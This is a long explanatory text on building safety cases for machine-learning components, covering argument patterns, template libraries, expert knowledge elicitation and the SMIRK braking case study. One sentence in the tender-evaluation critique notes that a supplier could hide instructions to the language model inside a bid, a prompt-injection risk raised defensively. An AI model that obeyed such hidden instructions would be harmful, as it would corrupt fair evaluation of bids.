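A team that knows how the score works and follows this instruction would reject the 0.90 target, because it would easily think of the detector that misses every tenth sign. Hawkins and colleagues expect users of AMLAS to have a basic understanding of machine learning, safety engineering and autonomous systems. A team without that understanding could fill in every row of the table and still approve the target. As a team gains experience, it can skip or combine steps, as long as it records why the objective still holds.

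## Turning past arguments into reusable patterns and templates

An organisation can use the argument patterns that come with AMLAS and also make patterns from its own past cases. If the expert has argued soundly that one detector passed its tests, her successors can reuse the structure of that argument and replace the facts when they test the next detector.

The idea of reusable patterns comes from software design, where engineers catalogue general solutions to recurring problems. In *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024) credit Tim Kelly of the University of York with bringing it to safety arguments. They reviewed 92 studies from the past two decades and found that researchers had begun to publish patterns for systems that use machine learning.

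A pattern fixes the parts of an argument that apply to a whole class of systems and leaves the rest open. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) shows how this looks in GSN. Curly brackets mark a blank, and a small triangle under a box means its blanks still need filling. A hollow diamond means the argument beneath the box is still missing. Other symbols show that a branch is optional, offers alternatives or repeats, for example once for each hazard.

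Beginners can easily mistake filling in a blank for supporting a claim. Replacing {model} with "stop-sign detector" removes the triangle that marks the claim as uninstantiated, but it adds no support for the claim.

### What a pattern needs besides a diagram

In *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*, Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz (2017) examined 31 sources and catalogued 45 general-purpose patterns. The most thorough sources described each pattern under 13 headings taken from software design, including its intent, when it applies and the consequences of using it. But 18 of the 45 patterns came from sources that gave only their structure.

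A pattern published only as a diagram is risky to reuse because authors usually derive patterns from a handful of similar cases, and the diagram alone doesn't show whether the pattern suits a new one. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, warn that most patterns have important limits on how far they generalise, and advise readers to check that a pattern is appropriate before using it.

A usable description needs at least seven parts. Here they are for a pattern that argues from test results:

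| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To argue from tests on unseen data that a trained model fails rarely enough |
| Conditions of use | The model doesn't change in service. Someone can tell whether each output was right. The testers can sample the conditions in which the system will work. |
| Structure | One claim, its context, the test results, and an argument for trusting those results |
| Blanks | The model and its version, the requirement, the operating environment, the test data, the results, the reasons |
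| Evidence expected | A test plan dated before the tests, the results, and a record of who gathered the data and how |
| Known misuses | Counting successive video frames as independent trials. Mixing hard cases into the sample that estimates the failure rate. Setting the pass mark after seeing the results. |
| Filled example | One good and one bad, with the differences explained |

### One pattern, filled in twice

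The structure in this example comes from *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020). The top claim is that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements in a defined operating context. Each piece of context and the test evidence also have markers, which show where whoever writes the safety case has to add a separate argument for trusting that item.

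That separate argument has its own pattern, "{activities} ensure {desiderata} for {artefact}", where desiderata are the qualities the artefact should have. Verification should be comprehensive, relevant to the context of use, comprehensible to safety experts and independent of development.

The table fills in a simplified version for the stop-sign detector's requirement on missed signs. The figures are invented.

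| Line of the pattern | Filled without reasons | Filled with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| {Model} satisfies {requirement} in {environment} | The detector satisfies its requirement on UK roads. | Version 4.2, at the confidence threshold the car uses, satisfies the missed-sign requirement on British roads, except in snow or heavy fog. |
| {Environment} | UK roads in normal weather | Speeds up to 60 mph, day and night, in the listed grades of rain and light fog. The car won't drive itself in other conditions. |
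| {Requirement} | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | The detector recognises the sign too late for normal braking in fewer than 1% of approaches. The hazard analysis allows 1% because the car also checks a map of known signs. |
| {Test data} | 12,000 images | 473 approaches to different signs, sampled to match the roads and weather the car will meet. A separate set holds the hard cases. |
| {Results} | A score of 0.93 | One late recognition in 473 approaches. The team fixed the number of approaches, and the one permitted failure, before testing. |
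| {Activities} ensure that the evidence is comprehensive | Extensive testing ensured full coverage. | The sample includes every listed condition. The team made only 14 further approaches in heavy fog. Even with no failures, these support only a failure rate below about 19%, so the claim excludes heavy fog. |
| … relevant | The images were realistic. | The test car had the production camera, computer and software library. |
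| … comprehensible | The safety team received the report. | The report shows the one failure frame by frame. A parked lorry hid the sign until late. |
| … independent | The quality team ran the tests. | People outside the development team chose the roads and gathered the footage. The developers saw none of it before release. |
| Remaining doubt (an added line) | None | The approaches took place on 41 days, so a day's weather affected several of them. One failure is too few to show whether failures cluster. |

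The detector could be dangerous even if every entry in the middle column is true. A model can score 0.93 and never find 7% of signs. The 12,000 images could come from less than seven minutes of video at 30 frames a second. "Extensive testing ensured full coverage" restates the claim it is meant to support.

The right-hand column takes far more work, and some of that work changes the claim. For example, the author drops heavy fog from the claim after finding too little data. A reviewer can also disagree with what the column says. Someone who knows the map might object that the map leaves out temporary signs, which would make the 1% allowance too generous.

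The evidence in published examples can be weak too. For a system that reads hospital scans, Picardi and colleagues give an example requirement that the data come from all four models of MRI machine used in UK hospitals. Their example of evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four, which would be true even if only one scan came from the fourth model.

### The York, Adelard and CSIRO libraries

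Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns alone don't identify the evidence a team must produce or the activities that produce it. They therefore paired the patterns with a development process, as AMLAS does. This suits beginners, who can see which task fills each blank in a pattern. For instance, the development log supplies reasons for trusting the model. Like AMLAS, though, the patterns cover only one component and take the system's safety requirements as given.

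Adelard, a London safety consultancy, took a different approach for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a legal template for a will, which needs only the details because a lawyer has already done the thinking, with a Word template, which handles the routine parts and leaves the thinking to the user. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted their templates to work as scaffolding, closer to the Word template, so they surrounded each diagram with discussion.

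Their templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor for the learned component, a sensor based on machine learning, and changes to the system over time. They use CAE and add a "side claim" that justifies each step of the argument. For example, if an author replaces the claim that a detector is reliable enough with the claim that it meets a list of requirements, the side claim must establish that the list is well defined, complete and valid. An author who had to defend "a score of 0.90 means the detector finds enough signs" with a side claim would have a good chance of noticing that the statement is false.

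The Adelard templates also come with lists of defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as footage of the car running a stop sign. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as finding that the test images came from the same roads as the training images. As doubts arise, the author adds claims and evidence to answer them.

This is probably the most useful of the three libraries for an experienced author, but it is demanding. It runs to 135 pages, and its diagrams often leave out the side claims for brevity. Bloomfield and colleagues say a real case would need those claims, so a beginner who copies the diagrams will produce an incomplete case.

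CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published the newest of the three. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the parts of a safety case into types. They wanted something more general than templates for a single risk, such as the existing template for arguing that a model can't mount serious cyberattacks.

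| Part | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based | The system is safe outright, or at least as safe as a named alternative |
| | Constrained | It is safe within stated limits |
| | Capability-limited | It can't do the harmful thing, because of outside controls or the model's own limits |
| Argument | Demonstrative | Several layers of control together are enough |
| | Comparative | The system does no worse than a baseline |
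| | Risk-based | Its estimated risk is below a threshold, or it follows a risk framework |
| | Causal | The team has found and removed the cause of a failure |
| | Capability-oriented | The limits on what the system can do will hold |
| | Normative | The system conforms to an accepted standard |
| Evidence | Empirical | Tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and user studies |
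| | Comparative | Benchmarks against people or other systems |
| | Model-based | Calculations and simulations of risk |
| | Expert-derived | Structured expert judgement |
| | Formal | Mathematical proofs |
| | Operational | Logs and other records from real use |
| | Mechanistic | Analysis of the model's internal workings |

The types overlap on purpose, so a team needn't spend long deciding where an argument belongs. Lee and colleagues combine them into four patterns, which cover hazards that only testing reveals, comparisons where nobody knows the right answer, systems that keep changing, and numerical safety thresholds. Each pattern describes a problem and gives suitable claims, arguments and evidence, along with an example structure. A heading for known misuses would have been helpful, but there isn't one. One of the model arguments rests on the premise that "no system that follows this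 framework poses unacceptable risks". The conclusion follows from the premise, but hardly any organisation could support the premise, and a beginner might copy it without noticing the problem.

| | York | Adelard | CSIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One learned component | Autonomous systems with learned components | AI systems generally, including generative ones |
| Notation | GSN | CAE with side claims | CAE |
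| Main help to the author | A task to fill each blank | Discussion and lists of doubts | Types to combine, and four patterns |
| Reasons required | For each item of context and for the test evidence | For each step of the argument | For comparators, thresholds and evidence quality |
| Trials reported with the library | Evaluation with industrial partners, still under way in 2020 | Two workshops with experts | One worked case |

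An inexperienced team with a conventional detector or classifier should probably start from York's patterns and add doubts from Adelard's lists. CSIRO's library is more useful for generative systems, which the other two barely cover.

### CSIRO's tender-evaluation case

Lee and colleagues say one reason to have templates is that "teams without formal safety-case experience" often have to do the work. Their only worked case is a pilot system that scores bids for government contracts. Ordinarily, two people score each bid independently and then settle their differences. In the pilot, the language model GPT-4o replaces one of them, with the bid and the scoring criteria given in its prompt. The developers deliberately avoided training it on past decisions, which could have inflated its agreement with the human reviewers.

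Nobody can say what the correct score for a bid is, so the system doesn't meet one of the verification pattern's conditions of use. Lee and colleagues instead use their pattern that covers comparisons without a right answer. Its top claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two human reviewers and 2.8% between a human and the AI. In the safety case, this counts as a success because 2.8% is 0.2 percentage points lower than the human figure and is below a 5% threshold. The conclusion is that the government can safely adopt the system.

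These numbers measure only consistency, so they don't support so broad a claim. Lee and colleagues report that the trial also measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications, but they give no figures for either. Reviewers can agree with each other and still be unfair, for example if they both favour large suppliers. And if inconsistency means the share of bids on which the reviewers disagreed, 0.2 points is less than half a bid.

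The threshold is also confused. In the pattern, it limits how much worse the new process may be than the old, but the case compares it with 2.8%, the new process's total inconsistency. By that comparison, a process with 4.9% inconsistency would pass, although it would be clearly less consistent than two humans. If 5 points were instead the permitted increase, inconsistency could rise to 8%. Tests of this kind normally allow a margin, but the author has to justify its size, and this one is larger than the humans' total inconsistency.

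A comparison can also miss hazards that the old process never had. For example, a supplier could hide instructions to the language model in the text of a bid. The pattern provides for such attacks through adversarial "games", in which people or other AI systems probe for hidden failures, but the case leaves these games out. The case also leaves out the argument that the human process is a suitable baseline, on the grounds that procurement policy already accepts that process.

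The people who designed the templates also filled them in, and they report no trial with anyone else, so the case doesn't show that inexperienced teams can use them. If anything, it is a reason for caution, because the people who knew the pattern best skipped two of its parts and still reached a confident conclusion.

### When a full template hides a bad argument

The tender case illustrates the main objection to patterns. A filled template looks complete even when its argument doesn't fit the system, so it can hide work that would be obvious when starting from a blank page.

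Kuramitsu (2015), in *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, describes a real failure of this kind in an online service for programming classes in Japan. The service's operator, an engineer with more than ten years' experience, used a failure-avoidance pattern in which monitoring detects the symptom of a failure and someone mitigates it before the service stops. One of the operator's claims was that the servers could scale out (add capacity as demand grew), but the operator had never tested this with real traffic. The class instructor and the service's owner trusted the operator's expertise and raised no objection.

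The service went down in the middle of a class. The operator first suspected software bugs and took three weeks to discover that about 40 students had connected almost at once. The safety case assumed 100 students working from home, with at most five connected at the same time. The service wasn't safety-critical and had no learned component, but a detector could easily fail in the same way if someone copied an assumption about traffic or weather into its safety case from an earlier one.

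Reviewers can miss such gaps as well. Yamamoto, Morisaki and Atsumi (2017), in *A Practical Approach to develop assurance case*, had 14 graduate students write cases for the heating control of an electric water boiler. Two other students with experience of such cases then reviewed them. The reviewers reported no missing items when they simply read the cases, but found 25 when they redrew each case as a network of risks, countermeasures and evidence, though they had the advantage of a second look. Many of the cases listed plenty of risks but no countermeasures.

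A well-written pattern states its conditions of use, which can help an author who reads them honestly. But an author with a deadline may decide that a condition "more or less" holds, and none of these sources tests how often authors respect such conditions. A sensible precaution is to have somebody else confirm that the conditions hold before the author fills in the pattern.

Another reply is to make justifications mandatory, which a little evidence supports. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz inserted patterns into an existing safety case of about 750 elements for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. One pattern required definitions of the pump's intended use and environment, which the original case had never stated explicitly. This was a single trial by the people who built the pattern catalogue, but it suggests that required fields can reveal missing information. They can't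 ensure that the information is any good, because people can fill a justification field with a generic claim such as "extensive testing ensured full coverage".

The evidence for stating doubts explicitly is somewhat better. Before the Japanese service opened, its operator reviewed the developer's claims and raised nine objections. One was that nobody was backing up the students' work, and the operator agreed to make regular backups. So within this one project, challenging the claims worked when the reviewer had the relevant knowledge and would have to live with the faults, but failed when the reviewers deferred to an expert. There is similar evidence from the team that Diemert and colleagues heard about, which found some 25 problems the first time it looked for doubts. But a beginner can also treat a standard list of doubts as another form to fill in, copying the standard answers along with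 the doubts.

### Patterns in the hands of beginners

The closest test with beginners appears to be a small study by Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*. They trained 18 master's students in three methods of hazard analysis, then showed them a draft pattern for turning the results into a safety argument. The students worked in groups of three on anti-lock brakes, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and train doors. Four of the six groups could use the pattern directly.

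This shows that most groups of trained students can fill in a pattern, but not that the pattern helped. No group worked without it, and Gleirscher and Carlan don't report whether the arguments were sound.

Other work concerns speed or feasibility. Yamamoto and colleagues found that a pattern-based tool cut the time to draft one case from 275 minutes to 47. The case had 218 claims, so the faster draft took about 13 seconds per claim, which is hardly enough time to read each one. Researchers have since tried using language models to fill in the blanks in patterns, as in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024). *An evaluation of argument patterns to reduce pitfalls of applying assurance case* (Yamamoto and Matsuno, 2013) and *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow* (Yamamoto, 2014) propose patterns to prevent mistakes engineers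 make when writing cases. The first paper evaluates its patterns on a network-management system, and the second on a smart-card application.

None of these trials with students or engineers involved a learned component. An organisation could run a small experiment by giving half of its newcomers the verification pattern and the other half only the test results. Reviewers who don't know who had the pattern would then look for errors in the arguments. The organisation should also give the first group a system that doesn't meet the pattern's conditions of use, such as a model that retrains itself every week, and count how many decline to fill in the pattern.

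## Recording experts' judgements so that others can follow them

Patterns and templates have space for an author's reasons, but experts often struggle to explain them. After years of practice, they make many decisions without noticing, so they leave those decisions out when they describe their work.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much experts leave out when they teach a procedure. Medical researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck, and compared the lessons with a full list of steps they had drawn up with three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. When an interviewer asked them structured questions, the share of steps they described rose from 44% to 66%, which still left out about a third of the procedure.

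That study covers three people and one operation, but machine-learning teams report a similar problem. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from car and telecommunications companies. Four described a lack of guidelines for choosing training data, which Heyn and colleagues trace partly to "grown habits" that nobody had properly documented. One engineer wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. The company's data presumably already contains some proportion of each, but without a recorded reason for those proportions, nobody can defend them or tell when to change them.

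### Questioning an expert about a past case

Psychologists have a family of methods for drawing out this kind of knowledge, called cognitive task analysis. One of the most common is the critical decision method. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein and two colleagues developed it in 1988 while working with fire crew commanders.

Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe an interview that goes over the same case four times. First, the expert picks a difficult case in which she made the decisions herself and recounts it without interruption. The interviewer then tells it back, and the two of them correct the account and mark the points where the case could have gone another way. Next, the interviewer asks about each of those points in turn, covering what information she used, what else she considered, why she rejected it, and how sure she was.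 Finally, the interviewer asks what would have happened in other circumstances and what a novice would have done.

The final round is especially useful for a safety case, because successors can use the answer to "what would have changed your mind?" to judge when to revisit a decision. Suppose someone had interviewed the author of the stop-sign case before she resigned. The answers here are invented.

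| Her decision | What would have changed it |
|---|---|
| Treat the two cameras as comparable | More noise in low light. She didn't check lens glare, because all the test drives took place under cloud. |
| Use four grades of fog | A grade in which the score varied widely from one drive to the next. She would have split it in two. |
| Accept a lower score in fog after a software update | A score below 0.90, or misses that bunched together at one distance, whatever the score. |

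The first answer reveals a gap in the evidence, and the third contains a test that appears nowhere in the finished case.

The interviewer has to know enough about the subject to follow up such answers, so a colleague from the same team may do better than an outsider. The method also takes time. One study that Brown and colleagues describe collected over 51 hours of interviews from 31 emergency commanders, an average of more than an hour and a half each. Brown and colleagues also report a guideline that at least three to five experts are needed to identify how experts in a field think. An organisation with only one expert could borrow others from a partner or bring back someone who has retired.

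People forget, and sometimes make up a better reason than the one they had. Brown and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that the aim is to learn how experts think, not to establish exactly what happened. That defence is weaker for a safety case, where a reviewer may accept a claim because of the stated reason. The interviewer should therefore have the old test results and drafts to hand, and the record should distinguish reasons the team wrote down at the time from those the expert reconstructed later.

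### Watching an expert work on a new case

Another way to avoid relying on an expert's faulty memory is to give her a case she has never seen, such as the test report for another team's detector, and ask her to think aloud as she reads it. An observer notes which page she turns to first, what makes her stop and what missing information she asks for. If she goes straight to the dates of the test drives, the observer can ask why. She may never have mentioned the dates in an interview, because she checks them automatically.

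It helps to remove a report's conclusions before an expert reads it, so that she has to reach her own. *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts* is a guide to making scenarios that also stop before the outcome. It recommends drawing out the expert's knowledge first, then building the scenarios and testing them. The same material can later be used as a training exercise.

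*The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counted 73 uses of interviews and only ten of thinking aloud. The two methods complement each other, since an interview covers decisions that took months and a think-aloud session catches habits that the expert wouldn't think to report.

### What to write down and what to learn side by side

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain from long experience and seldom put into words. They can explain some of it when asked the right questions, and there is evidence that their explanations help learners.

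Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, tested this with the same airway operation. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to ordinary teaching or to teaching based on interviews with six experts. When the trainees performed the operation on a model, those taught from the interviews scored an average of 17.75 out of 19, compared with 15.14 for those taught the ordinary way. The two groups' scores on a written test of the procedure did not differ significantly.

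The comparison was not entirely fair, because the scoring checklist came from the same expert interviews as the new teaching materials and the groups had different instructors. But Brown and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 20 training studies with an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put the average trainee above about 81% of the comparison group.

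None of this research concerns safety cases. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* comes closest to engineering, describing critical-decision interviews with programmers expert at debugging complex systems.

A written record works best for things that can be stated in a sentence and checked later, such as the options, the figures, the reasons and the circumstances that would change the decision. It works less well for judgements that depend on recognising a pattern. An expert may glance at a set of test images and sense that too many come from one stretch of road. She can write "look for near-duplicates", but a newcomer still has to learn what a suspicious set looks like. The same goes for deciding where the edge of a half-hidden sign lies, or whether a result is too good to be true.

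To learn these skills, a newcomer needs to work through real examples beside an expert, including some where the expert changes her mind. Records can support this if they include the images. A newcomer will learn more from a page of borderline images, each with the expert's verdict and a line of explanation, than from a paragraph describing them.

### A decision record for a detection threshold

Recording a judgement when the team makes it is easier than recovering it in an interview years later. A decision record is a short note that lists the choice, the rejected options, the reasons, the assumptions, the remaining doubts, the owner and the event that would reopen the decision. Most of these entries answer questions from the critical decision interview.

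SMIRK is a useful system to try this on because its developers published so much about it. It is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the full safety case for its learned component, with all 34 artefacts listed in the 2021 version of AMLAS. The team came from Swedish companies and research organisations. It included none of AMLAS's authors, although they gave the team a workshop.

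When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second learned model checks whether that part of the image is too unlike the training data to trust. If the image passes this check and satisfies some simple rules, the car brakes.

As with the stop-sign detector, the team had to choose a confidence threshold for the boxes. The table shows what a full record of that decision could look like.

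| Entry | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Count a box as a pedestrian if its confidence is at least 0.448. | Development log |
| Rejected options | At 0.35, there were too many false positives. At 0.60, the detector missed too many distant pedestrians. | Invented |
| Reasons | At 0.448, false positives on 27,843 validation images met the limit of 0.1% per image. Unwanted braking gives the driver no chance to react, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses. | Development log; hazard analysis |
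| Assumptions | Other objects on the road will fool the detector no more often than the cylinder in the validation images did. | Inferred from the data log |
| Remaining doubts | The detector had trained on the same cylinder, so it may do worse on other shapes. | Inferred from the data log |
| Owner | The lead developer, with the agreement of a safety engineer | Invented |
| Reopen if | Someone retrains the detector, changes the camera or adds a new kind of object, or false positives exceed 0.1% on any later data. | Invented |

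The development log records the choice and a reason. The team wrote that it chose the threshold to meet the limit "with a safety margin", but the rate it gave was 0.1%, which is the limit itself. A successor therefore can't tell how large the margin was, or whether there was one. The article also includes precision and recall curves for other thresholds, from which a successor could reconstruct part of the trade-off, but not the team's view of it.

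The last event in the table happened almost immediately. On the next dataset, which contained cones and spheres, the false positive rate within 80 metres was 0.42%. The team kept the threshold and relied on the check for unfamiliar images, which the project mainly set out to develop. That may well have been right, but if the record had included a reopening event, someone would have had to consider a higher threshold and write down why the check was better.

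### Logs for data, assumptions, verification and known errors

Decision records explain single choices. Successors also need running logs that show what the team did, and SMIRK has examples of most of them.

| Log | What a successor needs from it | What SMIRK's team recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What is in each data set, how the team made or chose it, and why | Scripts that regenerate every image. Each set has different simulated people and shapes, because the simulator offers so few that sharing them would make the sets too alike. |
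| Assumptions | Each condition the design relies on, and the parts that depend on it | No separate log. The assumptions are spread across several documents. |
| Verification | Who tested the model, on which data, against which limits | Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model ran the tests. They reported results separately by distance, walking speed, sex and age, and for people partly outside the picture. |
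| Known errors | Where the component fails, how often, and what the rest of the system does about it | The detector is weak on people partly outside the picture and on children beyond 80 metres. The check for unfamiliar images is unreliable within 10 metres. |

Some assumptions are well documented. The four-second limit, for example, came from an earlier braking system. The team confirmed it during a research visit and then calculated braking distances at different speeds to make sure it suited SMIRK. Anyone who changes the brakes or the top speed will know which calculation to repeat.

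Assumptions are easy to lose when they have no separate log. Borg and colleagues mention in their description of the component that once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, however it looks in later frames. They justify this rule on the grounds that only one object appears in each scene. According to AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, a later data set adds scenes with several pedestrians. Anyone who uses it to extend SMIRK will have to revisit the rule, because the system could confuse one person with another it has already rejected. They would learn this from an entry in an assumptions log, which AMLAS has required only since its 2025 version.

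Logs should also record what didn't work. The team first applied its check to the whole camera image, but the background hid any difference between a person and a cone. It then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object, and stretching the contents of the bounding box to a standard shape worked best. Recording the failed attempts could save a successor weeks of repeating them.

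### What SMIRK's check gained and lost

On the verification data, the detector alone produced more than twice the permitted number of false positives. The check for unfamiliar images solved that problem but caused many more misses.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |
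| Runs of five frames with at least two misses, within 80 metres | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The check compresses the picture of the object and then rebuilds it. The model has learned to rebuild pictures of the people in its training data, so a large error suggests that the object is something else. But the object may also be a person who looks different from those in the training data.

Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for every false positive removed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common people and other objects are on the road, which the test data do not reliably show. The verification results for men, women and children add up to 207,884 images and 534 false positives at all distances, while the totals are 208,884 and 990. The remaining 1,000 images, with 456 false positives, must be those of the cubes and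 pyramids, so the detector alone produced almost one false positive for every two images of a shape.

The overall rate of 0.21% looks low because nearly all the test images contained a real pedestrian. In use, the detector runs only when the radar finds something in the car's path, so the rate for objects that aren't people matters far more for unwanted braking. The check eliminated all 456 of these errors and rejected fewer than 2% of the images in which the detector had correctly found a person. On those figures, the trade-off looks much better than nine to one.

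However, 2,546 of the 2,762 new misses were images of one figure, a male road worker. The three people in the training data were a man in casual clothes, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes, so the system had probably not been trained on an outfit like the road worker's. This is a serious weakness in a system for country roads, where drivers are likely to meet road workers. The rule that an object stays rejected makes it worse, because a single bad frame can stop the car from braking for him at all.

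The log of known errors covers children and people partly outside the picture but not the road worker. The team included him in four of its 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and repeated each once with small random changes, making eight runs. SMIRK braked in all of them. But even if the runs were independent, they would support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 31%.

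The last row of the table has two limits because the safety case gives two. The requirements allow up to 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one miss, but the team applied a limit of 3% in the test results. The detector alone meets both limits. With the check, 2.3% of sequences fail, so SMIRK meets only the 3% limit. One of the figures may be a mistake, or the team may have relaxed the limit for a good reason. Borg and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements depends on the 3% limit.

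### Finding a misprint by adding up

The published results also contain a misprint, which a reader can find by adding the detections and misses. The test counts each image of a pedestrian as one or the other. The check can turn detections into misses but can't change the number of pedestrians, so the total must be the same with and without the check.

Within 50 metres, the detector alone found 86,847 pedestrians and missed 165:

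86,847 + 165 = 87,012

In one table of results, the figures with the check are 84,085 detections and 2,972 misses:

84,085 + 2,972 = 87,057

That is 45 too many. Another table gives 2,927 misses, which fits:

84,085 + 2,927 = 87,012

Someone probably copied the table's 50-metre figures, 2,972 misses and a recall of 0.9805, from the end of the 80-metre row, two rows higher. Both figures fit the 80-metre counts, so a swap of two digits is less likely. The correct recall within 50 metres is 84,085 ÷ 87,012, or about 0.966, so the misprint makes the miss rate close to the car look like 2.0% when it was 3.4%.

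Records should include the raw counts for every result, with and without each safeguard, and the totals those counts come from. A reader who sees only percentages, or only misses, cannot find everything the full counts would show.

Adding up the figures doesn't catch every error. For images of children after the check, one table lists 4,174 misses and another lists 4,329. Each figure, added to the detections beside it, gives 67,534, so someone would have to rerun the test to find out which is right. The software for doing so is in the *SMIRK* repository, which the Swedish research institute RISE maintains.

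### "How can a detected pedestrian ever be a FP?"

Borg and colleagues quote this question as typical of newcomers (FP stands for false positive). The team counted a detection as correct only if the overlap score between the detector's box and the true box was at least 0.5. In one of their examples, the detector finds a pedestrian but draws too small a box, so the score is only 0.3. This counts as a false positive, even though braking would be the right response.

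The team spent a lot of time getting everyone to understand the difference between a false positive from the detector and unwanted braking. It settled on using "false positive" only for the detector's boxes and "ghost braking" for a car that brakes when it shouldn't. It also recommends internal training on these measures. An engineer who reads "23 false positives" as 23 cases of unwanted braking will misjudge the system, because all 23 were loosely drawn boxes around people.

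Even the team's own summary is unreliable. According to the summary, the 330 false positives within 80 metres came about equally from pyramids and children, but the breakdown by distance shows that at most 24 came from people of any kind. The even split fits the errors at all distances, which include many images of children too far away for the system to need to detect them.

Borg and colleagues also drew a lesson about choosing between trained models. The detector software's default formula puts 90% of the weight on how tightly the boxes fit, averaged over ten levels of strictness. They replaced it with a single score at an overlap of 0.5, because a simpler measure is easier to explain in a safety case. The people involved have to agree on the formula, since it determines which errors the chosen model tends to make. The team recorded the default, the replacement and the reason, so a successor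 who cares more about exact positions can see what to change.

### The limits of a simulated country road

SMIRK shows that a team can apply AMLAS without its authors taking part, but only under very easy conditions. The simulated car drives on a single-lane country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright. The simulation uses only eight human figures and five simple shapes. Even so, Borg and colleagues found that the safety case became large.

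The simulator also limited what the team could learn, because its scenes contained only what someone had scripted. They had none of the mailboxes, animals and shadows common in real footage. The detector could not tell people from simple shapes until its training data included pictures of cylinders. The check's perfect record on four other shapes is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on real objects.

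The safety case also leaves out much of the car. The team assumed that everything around the learned component already met ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. RISE warns that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and the team had to remove most of the information about who had contributed what. Such restrictions make it hard to fill in the "owner" entry of a decision record. Before the work starts, an organisation could agree with its lawyers to name roles instead of people in the published version and keep the names in an internal one.

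Storing the data was difficult too. The images and labels take up about 185 gigabytes, and none of the project's partners volunteered to keep them for the long term. AI Sweden, a national non-profit centre, agreed to do it after lengthy negotiations. Without those images, nobody could rerun the test to find out which figure for the children is right.

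## Setting the competence each role needs and training people to it

Good records help a newcomer only if they know what to look for. Someone who doesn't know that detections and misses must add up to the same total will not notice the misprint in SMIRK's results, as several people presumably didn't before publication. An organisation therefore has to decide what each person must be able to do, and then train them to do it.

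Safety engineers distinguish competence from competency. Osborne and Nicholson, in *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, use definitions from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Competence is the ability to regularly carry out responsibilities to a recognised standard. A competency is a single skill, personal quality or piece of knowledge that contributes to competence, such as knowing how to calculate average precision.

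Under these definitions, an assessor looks at a person's competencies one at a time and treats the total as an indication of competence. This can mislead, because much of the difficulty in a safety case lies in combining them. An engineer could pass separate tests on deriving a limit on missed stop signs and explaining average precision, yet not notice that an average precision of 0.90 doesn't guarantee the limit. The phrase "on a regular basis" also means that one good safety case is not enough to show competence. A "recognised standard" barely exists for learned components, so an organisation has to write most of its own.

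A team can also be less competent than its members. Osborne and Nicholson attribute this to social interactions within the team, and they note that safety work is often spread across people who don't report to a safety manager. SMIRK's developers, for example, had plenty of expertise between them but lost time before they agreed on what "false positive" meant.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Its 2010 edition requires an organisation to ensure, and document, that everyone with safety responsibilities is competent for their particular duties. The competence required depends on factors such as the consequences of a failure, the novelty of the design and the amount of supervision. ISO 26262, the vehicle standard that SMIRK's team relied on for the rest of the car, similarly requires each person to have skills, competence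 and qualifications that match their responsibilities.

Neither standard lists what people should know about training data or about a machine-learning component's scores. A car maker could comply by keeping careful records of its engineers' training, even if those engineers don't know what verification data is.

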